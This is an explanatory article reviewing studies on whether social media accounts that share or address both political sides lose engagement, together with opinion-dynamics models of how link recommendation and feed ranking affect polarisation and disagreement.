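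Partisans had a higher PageRank than gatekeepers, particularly at higher thresholds. Garimella and colleagues suggest that accounts may benefit from "purity", meaning not following the other side. Mosleh and colleagues found that users were nearly three times as likely to follow back someone from their own party as someone from the other party. An account that follows 100 allies would therefore tend to gain more followers than one that follows 50 allies and 50 opponents, even if nobody checked whom either account followed.

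The data don't show why gatekeepers follow both sides. Gatekeepers could be open-minded readers who want to hear other arguments, or what the researchers call "sentinels", who monitor opponents to attack them. An open-minded gatekeeper might be willing to pass on good articles from the other side, but a sentinel who started sharing more of those articles would probably be doing so to mock them.

Garimella and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could identify the two groups without using their production and consumption scores. They set δ at 0.3 and gave the classifier information about each account's network position, profile and choice of words. Half of the accounts in each test belonged to the target group, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

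The classifier identified partisans with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, depending on the dataset, and gatekeepers with 66 to 75 per cent. Using words alone, it identified partisans with 73 to 78 per cent accuracy. The scores that defined partisans came only from the sites users linked to, so this result suggests that partisans also write differently, and it supports the idea that the production score reflects real differences in users' politics.

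According to Aalto University's *2.7 billion tweets confirm*, Garimella thought that finding and connecting gatekeepers would help spread information to both sides. Finding them would be harder than the reported accuracy suggests, because they are a small share of users. Suppose 50 users in 1,000 are gatekeepers and the classifier is right about 70 per cent of both gatekeepers and others. It would pick out 35 gatekeepers but also 285 other people, so only about one in nine of the accounts it selected would be a gatekeeper.

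### Whether sharing both sides causes the loss

Garimella told Science News that bipartisan users are "punished for being bipartisan". They did receive less approval in the data, but bipartisan accounts could get fewer reposts without anyone disapproving of them. Suppose a partisan account has 100 followers, all on its own side, and each reposts 3 per cent of the links that suit their politics. Its links average three reposts each. If a bipartisan account has 50 followers from each side with the same habits, each link suits only half of its audience and averages 1.5 reposts.

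Approval could also lead to partisanship. A user whose partisan links attract more reposts than their other links may start posting more of them. The study assigns each user one production score for the whole collection, so it can't show whether approval changed before or after the user's mix of links did.

Partisans may also differ from bipartisans in other ways that attract reposts. They didn't consistently post more or have older accounts, so those factors are unlikely to explain the difference. But they may be more famous, work in different professions or be better at writing short, quotable posts. Garimella gave Science News the example of Donald Trump, whose posts attracted a lot of attention, but Trump was a television celebrity before he was a politician. A better comparison would randomly assign otherwise identical accounts to share different mixtures of news. Later researchers have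 tested the price of bipartisanship in other ways.

### Centrists and people who share both extremes

The bipartisan label covers both people who share news from the two sides and people who share only centrist news, but the variance of their links' scores distinguishes them. Variance is the average squared distance from the user's mean score. It is zero for a user who posts only links that score 0.5. If half of a user's links score 0.1 and half score 0.9, each is 0.4 from the mean, so the variance is 0.16.

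Garimella and colleagues plotted variance against production score and got an upside-down U, with higher variance in the middle than at the ends. Bipartisan users therefore tended to share a wider range of sources than partisans, rather than only centrist ones.

The curve is low at both ends partly because of arithmetic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance can't exceed m(1 − m), where m is the mean, so a user near either end can't have a high variance. The limit is 0.25 for a user with a mean of 0.5 but only 0.09 for one with a mean of 0.1. The informative part of the curve is its height in the middle, where the variance could have been high or low.

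The comparisons of PageRank, reposts and likes still put all bipartisan users in one group, so they can't show whether people who share news from both sides face the same penalty as people who stick to centrist news. Some in the centrist group may receive little approval because their links are dull, rather than because they cross a political divide.

### What a news link leaves out

A site's overall score can also misrepresent its individual articles. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) examined news links that a panel of 1.6 million Twitter accounts shared in 2017 and 2018. The accounts were matched to voter records, so the researchers could estimate the politics of each story's audience as well as each site's. On a scale from −1 for the most Democratic audience to 1 for the least, the Wall Street Journal scored −0.34, close to the average of −0.39 for all news in the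 sample.

However, hardly anyone was sharing a typical Wall Street Journal story. The articles Republicans shared most were largely conservative opinion pieces, while Democrats favoured news reports that reflected well on their party or badly on the other. Sites with more partisan audiences varied less from story to story. Only 5 per cent of the New York Times' stories had an audience that differed substantially from the paper's average.

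Green and colleagues also asked people to judge which party 1,000 of the stories would appeal to. These judgements correlated at 0.75 with the scores for individual stories and 0.55 with the scores for whole sites. The researchers deliberately chose many stories whose two scores differed, so the gap would probably be smaller for a random selection.

A conservative who posts only the Journal's opinion columns could therefore count as bipartisan in Garimella and colleagues' study. If such people enjoy the same advantages as other partisans, counting them as bipartisan makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The price of bipartisanship could then be larger than the study suggests for people who really post both sides' views. The production score also treats all links alike, whatever the user writes beside them, so a Democrat who posts Fox News articles to ridicule them moves towards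 the middle of the scale. Followers' reactions to that Democrat reveal little about how they would treat someone who recommended the articles.

The scores also leave out everything that people post without a news link. A user who insulted the other party every day could count as bipartisan by linking to one moderate article a week. The scores would be particularly unreliable for ordinary users, who post little about news. In Pew Research Center's *Content analysis topline* (2021), which covers 620 American adults who posted on Twitter that summer, 72 per cent posted about news fewer than ten times in about 11 weeks, and not all of those posts would have linked to one of the 500 sites. The people in the political datasets were much more active, which makes their scores more reliable but less representative. Garimella and colleagues warn against applying the results to the general public.

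### Following an account and seeing its posts

The consumption score assumes that users see everything posted by the accounts they follow. This was more accurate for most of the period than it is now, because the feed was chronological until 2016, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). Even then, people missed posts that arrived while they were asleep or at work.

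Ranking can change how much news users see without changing its political balance much. Bakshy and colleagues found that ranking on Facebook in 2014 and 2015 made liberals 8 per cent and conservatives 5 per cent less likely to see an opposing story than one from their own side. If Twitter's early ranking had similarly small effects, the average leaning of the posts available to a user would be a reasonable estimate of the average leaning of the posts they saw.

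The same method would work less well today. Milli and colleagues found that news outlets were much more prominent in Twitter's chronological feed than in its ranked one, so the news links that a user's contacts post are a poor measure of what the user sees. The ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which the consumption score doesn't count.

This affects the findings on echo chambers and gatekeepers. Grace's consumption score of 0.45 makes her a gatekeeper, but she isn't holding back her conservative contacts' news if she never scrolls far enough to see their links. The comparison between partisan and bipartisan accounts is unaffected, because their labels depend only on what they share.

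## What later studies found about accounts that reach both sides

Garimella and colleagues classified accounts only by the news they linked to, and found that those with a mixture of sources were less central and received less approval. But people also reach the other side by addressing its members, joining forums where both sides argue, or posting things that both sides want to repost. Later researchers studied these activities separately and found that the disadvantage depended on the activity and sometimes on the party.

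### Politicians who address the other party

In *From Attention to Dialogue*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied US state legislators who used Twitter in 2020 and 2021. They separately measured the engagement legislators received when they replied to members of the other party, mentioned them, or reposted them.

The other person could be a legislator or an ordinary user. Biswas and Lin estimated the politics of ordinary users who followed at least three legislators by subtracting the number of Republicans they followed from the number of Democrats and dividing by the total. Someone who follows nine Democrats and one Republican scores (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8, which is above the 0.71 cut-off for counting as a Democrat. This left 1.17 million posts by 3,287 legislators, of which about 82,000, or 7 per cent, crossed party lines. Republicans sent 32 per cent of their replies to Democrats, while Democrats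 sent 5.6 per cent of theirs to Republicans.

Some legislators have much larger audiences than others, so Biswas and Lin compared each post's engagement with its author's usual engagement. They added up the post's likes, reposts, replies and quotes, then divided the total by 10 plus the author's median over the previous 14 days. If a legislator's median is 10 reactions, a post with 30 reactions scores 30 / (10 + 10), or 1.5. They then matched each cross-party post with a same-party post that had similar text, a similar date and a similar author. The table shows the estimated difference in engagement, in standard deviations.

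| Cross-party post | By Democrats | By Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | +0.09 | −0.18 |
| Mention | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| Repost | −0.12 | +0.16 |

Biswas and Lin found that Republicans got less engagement when they replied to Democrats or mentioned them. Democrats got slightly more when they did the same with Republicans, about 8 per cent for replies and 4.5 per cent for mentions. These differences are tiny in practice, since the median cross-party reply got a single reaction. More engagement also may not mean approval. Biswas and Lin couldn't see who had reacted, and their total includes replies, so a Democrat whose post drew many angry replies from Republicans would appear to have done well.

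Engagement also depended on the subject of the post. For both parties, cross-party mentions about Covid-19 got about 13 per cent more engagement than other cross-party mentions. Democrats got more engagement when they mentioned Republicans in posts about the Capitol riot of January 2021, but less when they raised the riot in replies, which were often hostile rebuttals.

### Why the figures for reposts conflict

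The table suggests that Democrats lose engagement when they repost Republicans, but the raw data seem to show a large gain. Democrats' reposts of Republicans had a median engagement of 3,291.5, compared with about 23 for their reposts of people on their own side.

Neither figure measures how the legislators' own followers reacted. Twitter's data give every repost the repost count of the original post. If a legislator reposts something that 3,000 people have already reposted, her repost shows a count of 3,000 even if none of her followers noticed it. The high raw median therefore means the Republican posts that Democrats reposted were already very popular.

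The matched estimate can go in the opposite direction because it compares each of these reposts with a similar repost of a Democrat, adjusts for the legislator's usual engagement, and leaves out about a fifth of cases that had no good match. But the counts are still those of the original posts, so Biswas and Lin kept reposts out of their main results. The apparent gain for Republicans who repost Democrats is just as unreliable.

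### Whether engagement led to more cross-party talk

Biswas and Lin also tested whether legislators repeated what worked. For each week, they compared how often a legislator's cross-party posts did better than usual with how often their other posts did, then looked at how much the legislator posted across party lines the following week.

Legislators whose cross-party mentions had drawn strong engagement made slightly more of them the next week, by about 2 per cent for Republicans and 1.3 per cent for Democrats. Replies showed no clear change. Republicans lost engagement on average by mentioning Democrats, but those who did well with it tended to continue. The engagement may not have caused the increase, since a legislator caught up in a two-week row over a bill would probably mention opponents more and attract more attention in both weeks.

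After successful cross-party mentions, legislators also used more opinionated and positive language in later ones, and Republicans used more words that explain causes. Anger and incivility did not increase in mentions or replies. Biswas and Lin see this as a shift towards more constructive discussion. However, they identified these styles from word lists, which don't show whom the positive words are for. One of their examples of positive emotion is a headline about a poll in which voters favoured Donald Trump over Joe Biden.

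### Mentions of opponents in nine countries

Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries*, found a more consistent penalty for bipartisanship. They took every public Twitter post from a 24-hour period in September 2022 and identified politically active users in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. They divided each country's users into two sides based on which politicians those users reposted. The sides were broadly left and right, except in Germany, where the main divide was between the governing parties and populists.

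Posts that mentioned someone from the other side received fewer likes than posts that mentioned someone from the author's own side. The difference was statistically significant in every country studied except Canada. People on the left received fewer likes for mentioning opponents in all nine countries. The same was true of people on the right in seven countries, but there was no clear difference for them in Canada and France.

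Differences in what the two studies measured may explain why these results seem to conflict with the small gains that Biswas and Lin found for Democrats. Falkenberg and colleagues counted only likes, ten minutes after each post appeared, and most of the users they studied were not politicians. They also compared posts by different people without adjusting for each author's usual engagement. If people who address opponents tend to have fewer followers, their posts would get fewer likes whatever they said.

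The type of post may matter too. Falkenberg and colleagues counted replies together with other posts, and replies tend to attract little attention. Among the state legislators, the median cross-party reply got one reaction, while the median cross-party mention got five or more. If people mostly address opponents in replies and praise allies in their own posts, some of the drop in attention that seems to come from crossing sides actually comes from replying.

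Opponents also seldom answered, so most of these accounts were addressing the other side without having a conversation with it. Users who were mentioned by someone on their own side mentioned that person in return in 8.2 per cent of cases, compared with only 2.2 per cent between opponents.

### Members of partisan communities who seek out disagreement

Some people look for opposing arguments in one place and then return to a community that agrees with them. Efstratiou (2024) studied such people on Reddit in *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*. Reddit users discuss topics in separate communities and vote comments up or down. In one of these communities, r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Its moderators require civility and good faith.

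Efstratiou identified the members of four partisan communities who had also posted in r/changemyview at least once. He compared each of them with a member of the same community who had joined at about the same time and commented about as often, but had never posted in r/changemyview. The table shows the average score (upvotes minus downvotes) of each group's comments in the partisan communities.

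| Home community | Also used r/changemyview | Similar members who didn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald (far right) | 6.54 | 7.54 | −13% |
| r/Conservative | 9.38 | 9.62 | −2% |
| r/SandersForPresident | 8.42 | 10.21 | −18% |
| r/ChapoTrapHouse (far left) | 12.25 | 13.29 | −8% |

The paper gives the range as 2.5 to 19 per cent because it divides each difference by the midpoint of the two averages. Members who sought out opposing views received fewer upvotes in all four communities, though the difference in r/Conservative was too small to be clear. Their average scores were still well above zero, so their communities didn't reject them. Most comments by the two groups scored about the same, and the averages differed largely because members who stayed away from r/changemyview wrote more of the most popular comments. This could still affect members' influence, because Reddit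 shows highly rated comments to more people.

Downvotes did not drive people out of r/changemyview in the short term. In a year of comments by 76,800 of its users, people whose last three comments there had all received downvotes were as likely to keep commenting in the forum as people with three upvoted comments. They had chosen a forum meant for disagreement, so they may be unusually willing to tolerate it.

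*The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic* found that Reddit users who took part in partisan discussions on both sides were 0.28 standard deviations more toxic than those who took part on one side only. In Efstratiou's comparison, members who used r/changemyview were usually less hostile than those who didn't. Some people visit the other side to understand it and others to pick a fight, so a study that counts both as bridging accounts mixes two different groups.

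### News outlets that both sides repost

News outlets can reach both camps without addressing anyone in particular. In *Reaching the bubble may not be enough*, Kobellarz, Brocic and colleagues (2021) looked for accounts that reached both camps on Twitter during the 2018 presidential election in Brazil and the 2019 federal election in Canada. They estimated each user's leaning from the user's political hashtags, then mapped who reposted whom.

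To find accounts between the camps, Kobellarz and colleagues adapted betweenness, a standard measure that counts how many of the shortest chains of reposts between other users pass through an account. A popular campaigner can score highly on the standard measure just by connecting supporters of the same party, so the researchers ignored chains that began or ended with one of the account's direct contacts on its own side. The verified accounts that scored highest on the adapted measure were mostly news media and journalists.

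The two sides reposted many of the same outlets but different articles. The correlation between users' leanings and those of the websites they reposted was 0.83 in Brazil and 0.70 in Canada, where 1 would be a perfect match. For individual articles, it was 0.89 in Brazil and 0.88 in Canada. None of the ten most-reposted articles in either country drew both sides, although sites such as Brazil's UOL and Canada's Global News did.

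The researchers calculated an article's leaning from the people who reposted it, which makes some correlation inevitable. When they assigned leanings at random, the correlation never rose much above 0.18, so this circularity explains little of the result. Green and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where Republicans and Democrats shared different articles from the Wall Street Journal.

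Kobellarz and colleagues conclude that people choose what suits them even after seeing articles that interest both sides. But they recorded what people reposted, not what people saw. Twitter's ranking could have shown left-wing users one set of UOL articles and right-wing users another, in which case some of the selection happened before users chose anything.

### Accounts that post something for each side

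*Followback Clusters, Satellite Audiences, and Bridge Nodes* (Beers, Schafer and colleagues, 2023) looked at individual accounts in 585 million reposts about voting and the 2020 US election. The researchers linked two accounts if at least 10,000 people had reposted both. This produced a network of 2,499 accounts, 1,385 in a pro-Trump camp and 1,114 in a pro-Biden one. Eight accounts carried 98 per cent of the links between the camps.

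Most of the eight accounts reached both sides by posting different things that appealed to different people. Several reported polls and election results, and each side reposted the numbers that favoured its candidate. The journalist Josh Gerstein reported neutrally on Trump's attempts to overturn the result in court. Trump's supporters reposted news of apparent victories, and Biden's supporters reposted news of the setbacks that followed.

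These connections could also be brief. Much of Gerstein's pro-Trump audience came from only two posts. When Beers and colleagues instead linked accounts that at least 100 people had each reposted five times, his account no longer connected the camps. The pollster Frank Luntz appeared to have a mixed audience mainly because his audience changed over time. It leaned slightly right before the election, and he gained a following among Biden's supporters after he affirmed Biden's victory.

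The Hill, a political news site, was one of the few accounts that both sides consistently reposted, often for plain statements of fact about the election. Trump's account also connected the two sides, but partly because Biden's supporters reposted him sarcastically. A network of reposts doesn't show whether both sides trust an account or one side admires it while the other mocks it.

These findings do not contradict the "price of bipartisanship" that Garimella and colleagues found in 2018. Beers and colleagues included only accounts with very large audiences, so an account that had lost its audience by reaching out to both sides could not have appeared in their network. The two studies also define a bridge differently. In the 2018 study, an outlet that links only to its own website would get that website's leaning score, no matter how politically mixed the people who repost it are.

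The alternating pattern suggests how large outlets cope with the disadvantage of reaching both sides. An outlet with millions of followers on each side can get by with posts that suit only half of its audience, which a teacher with 100 followers probably can't do.

### Wording posts for a wider audience

If an account loses reposts because of how it presents the news, better wording might help. Saveski, Beeferman and colleagues (2021), in *Engaging Politically Diverse Audiences on Social Media*, tested this with Frontline, a documentary series on American public television. They collected 566,000 posts by Frontline and five large news outlets, and 104 million reposts. They then trained a language model to predict, from a post's text alone, how politically mixed the people reposting it would be.

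They measured the mixture by entropy. If left-leaning users make up a share *p* of the audience and right-leaning users a share *q*, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*

The measure of audience mix is 1 when the two sides have equal shares and 0 when everyone is on one side. The model predicted more mixed audiences for posts with more positive words and fewer strongly opinionated words. Among the state legislators, however, opinionated language was associated with higher engagement in cross-party mentions, so the wording that draws a mixed audience may differ from the wording that increases engagement.

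Frontline's journalists then used the model to write pairs of posts about the same documentary, one with a higher predicted mixture than the other. In each of ten experiments, Saveski and colleagues ran both posts as Twitter advertisements, showing each to separate groups of left-leaning and right-leaning users. Each campaign reached about 9,000 people.

The post with the higher prediction attracted the more mixed audience in seven of the ten experiments. In one of these, left-leaning users' share of the engagement fell from 57.1 per cent to 53.6 per cent, which raised the entropy by 0.0108. The average increase in entropy over all ten experiments was 0.0062 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Seven successes out of ten is also weak evidence, because ten coin tosses produce seven or more heads about 17 per cent of the time.

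The more widely appealing posts also received 10 per cent fewer clicks, though this difference was not significant either (p = 0.14). The experiments give some evidence that wording can change who responds, but they don't show that it lowers the price of bipartisanship. An account that wants more readers doesn't benefit from a more balanced audience if the total shrinks. Twitter's advertising software also selected which members of each group saw the posts, so the people who saw the two versions may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't control.

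### Dislike of the message and loss of reputation

People may ignore a bipartisan account because they dislike some of its posts, or because they think less of anyone who deals with the other side. If they dislike only some of the posts, a conservative should still repost a conservative article from someone who posted a liberal one the day before, but if they think less of the account itself, even the conservative article should get fewer reposts.

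The evidence on news outlets better fits the explanation that partisans dislike the message. In Brazil, Canada and the United States, partisans reposted the articles and poll results they liked from outlets that also served their opponents. They didn't seem to hold the outlets' other posts against them, though they may never have seen those posts.

Efstratiou's results may have a similar explanation. A Reddit user's comment history is public, but few people are likely to check it before voting on a comment. The members who used r/changemyview also wrote longer comments in their home communities and used less confident language. Their peers could have been responding to this style without knowing that they argued with the other side elsewhere.

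Reputation probably matters more for people who are expected to be loyal, such as politicians. Falkenberg and colleagues found that Republicans on Twitter interacted with Liz Cheney, a Republican member of Congress, as if she were a Democrat, while many Democrats reposted her. Cheney had broken with her own side as a prominent critic of Trump, though, and a politician who only answers an opponent's question might not be treated this way.

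Psychologists have tested reputation more directly by asking people what they think of someone who listens to opponents. In *Seek and Ye Shall Be Fine*, Heltzel and Laurin (2021) found that people generally liked allies who tried to understand the other side, because those allies seemed tolerant and rational. People liked these allies less when they seemed to lend legitimacy to unacceptable views. Hussein and Wheeler (2024), in *Reputational Costs of Receptiveness*, found that being open to opposing views can damage a person's reputation. These results suggest that listening is often safe, and that the risk comes from appearing to endorse people whose views one's allies consider unacceptable.

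This could matter for the accounts in the 2018 study, because sharing an article looks more like an endorsement than asking a question does. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing people the same agreeable post from two accounts, only one of which had visibly shared the other side's news, but none of the Twitter studies did this.

### Whether hostility pays

Even a bipartisan account that nobody dislikes could get less engagement than partisan accounts if attacking opponents increases engagement. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-Group Animosity Drives Engagement on Social Media*, found that posts by US news outlets and members of Congress spread more when they referred to the opposing party.

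t'Serstevens, Cerina and Peper (2025), in *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians*, found a similar advantage in a country with eight parties in parliament. They used GPT-4o to classify 25,129 Twitter posts by 79 leading politicians as positive, negative or neutral. Criticism of another party received 3.18 times as many likes and 1.69 times as many reposts as praise for the politician's own party. (The paper's phrase is "3.18 more likes", but the figure is a ratio.)

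Praise for one's own side is easy to outperform, however, and a bipartisan politician would want to know how friendly posts about the other side perform. The table shows estimates for a politician in Sweden's left-wing bloc. The middle row was calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Type of post | Likes | Reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, about own bloc | 2.1 | 6.3 |
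| Positive, about the other bloc | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Negative, about the other bloc | 7.9 | 12.6 |

Politicians' positive posts about the other bloc received more likes than those about their own, but about a third fewer reposts. Readers may enjoy a gracious remark about an opponent but not want to pass it on to their followers. GPT-4o judged only the tone of the text, so some of the posts it rated positive may have been sarcastic.

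The numbers are also odd, because popular posts usually get more likes than reposts. The data may include posts that the politicians had only reposted, which would carry the original's repost count but no likes. Politicians mostly repost their own side, so including these posts would make praise for one's own side look less popular than it was and exaggerate the advantage of attacking opponents.

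Falkenberg and colleagues found that the most toxic tenth of posts received fewer likes than the rest in all nine countries, and the difference was statistically significant everywhere except Germany. This seems to contradict the other result, but several differences between the studies could explain it.

A post can criticise opponents without being toxic. Software scores a post as toxic if readers would probably find it rude or disrespectful, so a politician who writes that her opponents' budget would close three hospitals is criticising them without being toxic. Biswas and Lin's results support this distinction. When Republican legislators mentioned Democrats, angry words were associated with more engagement, but outright incivility was associated with about 21 per cent less. In replies, however, Republicans' incivility was associated with 18 per cent more engagement.

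The studies also differed in how they accounted for who was posting. t'Serstevens and colleagues adjusted for who wrote each post, while Falkenberg and colleagues compared toxic posts with politer posts by other people. Leading politicians have many supporters who like seeing an opponent criticised. An ordinary user who insults a minister in a reply may have so small an audience that a polite reply would get few likes too.

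The timing of the count could also matter, because ten minutes is long enough for an author's most attentive followers to react but not for a post to spread among strangers who enjoy the argument. Falkenberg and colleagues point out that Twitter might also have removed toxic posts or shown them to fewer people. Milli and colleagues found that a few months later Twitter's ranking promoted hostile political posts, so it can't have been suppressing hostility in general, though it may have treated abusive language differently.

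The most likely explanation is that criticising opponents attracts attention while abusing them often doesn't, at least outside replies. A bipartisan account can avoid abuse without losing much attention, but it may still get less than accounts that constantly criticise one side. If so, some of the price of bipartisanship found in 2018 came from the attention partisan accounts gained by criticising their opponents.

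## The trade-off between polarisation and engagement in models

An account that reaches both sides can lose engagement, and so might a platform that promotes such accounts or suggests links between the camps. Researchers often study the platform's trade-off with mathematical models, because a model lets them change every user's contacts or feed and calculate the effect on opinions. The results conflict. In some models, the links that users are likely to accept also bring opinions closer together, while in others, a platform that shows people what they agree with drives them apart. The results differ largely because the models rest on different assumptions about users' attention and what makes people engage.

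### Inner and expressed opinions

Many of these studies use a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an inner opinion, which never changes, and an expressed opinion, which does. Both lie between −1 and 1. At each step, everyone updates their expressed opinion:

new expressed opinion = (inner opinion + sum of contacts' expressed opinions) / (1 + number of contacts)

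A contact with a link of strength 2 counts twice. Links work in both directions, like Facebook friendships. The expressed opinions eventually settle.

Polarisation in this model is ideological, measured as the sum of the squared distances between each person's expressed opinion and the average. Disagreement is the sum of the squared differences in opinion between each pair of linked people, so it covers only people who are in contact. Conflict is polarisation plus disagreement.

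Suppose Hana has an inner opinion of 1 and Luis has one of −1. While they are strangers, each expresses their inner opinion. If they become linked, their expressed opinions both move to 0, then to 1/2 and −1/2, then 1/4 and −1/4, and eventually settle at 1/3 and −1/3.

| | Strangers | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed opinions | 1 and −1 | 1/3 and −1/3 |
| Polarisation | 2 | 2/9 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 4/9 |
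| Conflict | 2 | 2/3 |

Polarisation falls by almost 90 per cent, but Hana and Luis now each have a contact who disagrees with them, which neither had before. If people dislike disagreement enough to use the platform less, reducing polarisation in this way also reduces engagement.

*On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations* (Wang and Kleinberg, 2023) describes this model as the only one of opinion change whose predictions have been confirmed by a sustained series of experiments on people. However, many of the experiments it cites are about group decisions, which differ from scrolling through a feed. The model also makes a strong assumption that each person's inner opinion is fixed. If Hana and Luis lose touch after ten years, the model predicts that each will go straight back to their original opinion.

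### Why a new link never raises conflict

Wang and Kleinberg worked out how much conflict changes when a link of strength 1 joins any two people:

change in conflict = −(difference between their expressed opinions)² / (1 + r)

Here r measures the distance between the two people in the network before the link exists. It is small if they already have many short connections through others. For Hana and Luis, who have no other contacts, r is 2. Their opinions differ by 2, so the link changes conflict by −4/3, from 2 to 2/3.

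The result can't be positive, because neither the square nor r can be negative. People in the model settle on the expressed opinions that minimise the sum of their disagreement with contacts and their squared distance from their inner opinions. A new link adds a possible disagreement, so the lowest possible sum stays the same or rises. Conflict equals a fixed amount minus this sum, so it stays the same or falls.

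A guarantee that new links reduce conflict does not rule out a rise in polarisation. Suppose Nina has an inner opinion of 1 and two friends with inner opinions of −0.8, while Omar has an inner opinion of −1 and two friends with inner opinions of 0.8. Before they are linked, Nina expresses 0.1 and her friends express −0.35. Linking her to Omar pulls her down to 0.05, so she moderates her friends less and they move to −0.375. The same happens on Omar's side with the signs reversed. Polarisation rises from 0.51 to 0.57, although conflict falls slightly, from 1.32 to 1.30.

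On a single topic, conflict falls most when a new link joins two people who express very different opinions but are close in the network. If their opinions differ by 0.6, the link reduces conflict by 0.18 when r, their distance in the network, is 1, and by 0.30 when r is 0.2. Such pairs are unusual because people who are close in the network influence each other and tend to express similar views.

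Wang and Kleinberg also averaged conflict over many topics, drawing everyone's inner opinions at random. They simulated two large groups of 100 people, connected through two small groups of ten. New links within a large group reduced conflict least. Links between the large groups reduced it much more, especially when the two people already had contacts in the better-connected small group. Suggesting links based on shared contacts can therefore also reduce conflict, provided that those contacts connect the two large groups.

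### Whether more accurate recommendations reduce conflict

A link reduces conflict only if someone accepts it, so Wang and Kleinberg tested 13 methods of recommending links on two small networks from 2013. One had 548 Twitter users discussing an election in Delhi. The other had 556 people who had posted in Reddit's politics forum, with a link between any two who had another forum in common.

The researchers removed 100 real links at random and mixed them with 100 to 1,000 unlinked pairs of people. Each method then divided a total link strength of 100 among these pairs. Only the strength given to real links was added back to the network, and the rest was lost, as if the users had declined the suggestion. Each method's score was the resulting reduction in conflict as a share of the largest reduction that links of the same total strength could achieve.

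Scores varied widely. A neural network called R-GCN reached 0.95 on the Reddit data when real and false pairs were equally common, while the Jaccard index, a simple measure of shared contacts, mostly stayed below 0.2. Some, but not all, of the methods that were better at finding real links also reduced conflict more.

The test partly guarantees this agreement. Only real links could enter the network, and no new link can raise conflict, so a method that finds more real links has more chances to lower it. A more informative result comes from a method that ignored whether people would accept a link and chose whichever would reduce conflict most. It found the fewest real links of all 13 methods but still had the best conflict score most of the time, because those few links were so effective. The best links for reducing conflict are therefore not the same as the most likely ones, even if the two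 overlap.

### Less conflict and more stress

Accepting a suggestion is only one kind of engagement, and users may regret it afterwards. Wang and Kleinberg tested this possibility using a measure of unhappiness from earlier research. The measure adds people's disagreement with their contacts to the squared distance between their inner and expressed opinions. Hana and Luis's total unhappiness is zero when they are strangers. Linking them raises it to 4/3, with 4/9 from disagreement and 8/9 from the difference between their inner and expressed opinions.

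Conflict fell by exactly as much as unhappiness rose. Wang and Kleinberg proved that, in every network, any change to the links that reduces conflict increases unhappiness by the same amount, because the sum of the two depends only on people's inner opinions. They call this a paradox and leave it unresolved.

The result depends on treating all influence as pressure. If Luis gives Hana a good argument and she changes her mind, she may be content, but the model can't change her inner opinion, so it counts her as stressed. We therefore can't conclude that real users would be unhappier with more mixed contacts. But the result shows that a lower conflict score is poor evidence that people are enjoying the platform more.

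### When a platform shifts attention between existing contacts

Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, reached a much gloomier conclusion with the same model of opinions. Their platform adds no links. It changes the strength of existing ones, much as feed ranking can show a user more of one friend and less of another. They assume that people engage with content they agree with, so the platform tries to minimise disagreement:

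1. Users' expressed opinions settle on the current network.
2. The platform adjusts the links to make disagreement between those opinions as small as possible.
3. Users' opinions settle again on the adjusted network, and the process repeats.

The platform can't move the network too far from its original state, and it must keep the total strength of each user's links the same. If that total could fall, the platform could reduce disagreement by weakening users' links, which would amount to having people spend less time on the network.

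Chitra and Musco tried this on the same Twitter and Reddit networks that Wang and Kleinberg later used. When the platform could change the links by up to half, measured by the sizes of the two matrices of link strengths, polarisation rose about 60-fold on Twitter and 700-fold on Reddit. On Reddit, disagreement, which the platform was trying to reduce, also rose unless the platform could change the links by at least 70 per cent.

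A simplified network helps explain both results. Two camps of equal size have inner opinions of 1 and −1, and each person's links to the other camp have a total strength of c. Everyone in the first camp then expresses the opinion 1/(1 + 2c), and everyone in the other expresses its opposite. Links within a camp make no difference because they join people who already agree.

| Strength of links to the other camp (c) | Expressed opinions | Polarisation per person | Disagreement per person |
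|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 5 | ±0.09 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | ±0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | ±1 | 1 | 0 |

Halving the strength from 10 to 5 makes polarisation almost four times as large. Disagreement also rises, because the remaining links now join people whose opinions have moved further apart. Disagreement starts to fall only when hardly any contact is left. The platform doesn't account for this because it treats users' current opinions as fixed at each step.

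Chitra and Musco proved that random networks with two camps behave in much the same way. They call the starting point "fragile consensus", a state in which the two camps express similar opinions only because each keeps pulling the other towards the middle.

Polarisation can't exceed 1 per person in this model, so the Reddit network must have started below about 0.0015 for polarisation to increase 700-fold. The way Chitra and Musco estimated inner opinions also made a fragile consensus more likely. They took expressed opinions from the tone of people's posts and used the model's equations to work backwards to inner ones. For a user with 32 links, about the Reddit average, an expressed opinion 0.1 above the average of their contacts' implies an inner opinion 3.2 higher than the expressed one. Chitra and Musco capped inner opinions at 1, but such a user still has extreme inner views that only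 their contacts moderate. Wang and Kleinberg avoided working backwards by taking inner opinions directly from what people had posted.

Chitra and Musco also found a simple remedy. They added the sum of the squared link strengths to what the platform tries to minimise, which discourages it from concentrating attention on a few links. Two links of strength 1 add 2 to this sum, but one of strength 2 and one of strength 0 add 4. With the change, polarisation rose by no more than 4 per cent and disagreement by no more than 5 per cent. The remedy prevented nearly all of the harm, but any rise in disagreement is the opposite of what the platform wanted, so the result is weak evidence that a platform could keep the benefits of personalisation without the polarisation.

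### Adding, strengthening and replacing links

The two studies seem to contradict each other because they change the network in different ways. Wang and Kleinberg's platform adds links and leaves existing ones unchanged. Chitra and Musco's platform shifts strength from links between people who disagree to links between people who agree. Adding a link never increases conflict, so removing one can never reduce it, and in the simplified network, strengthening links within a camp does not offset the loss.

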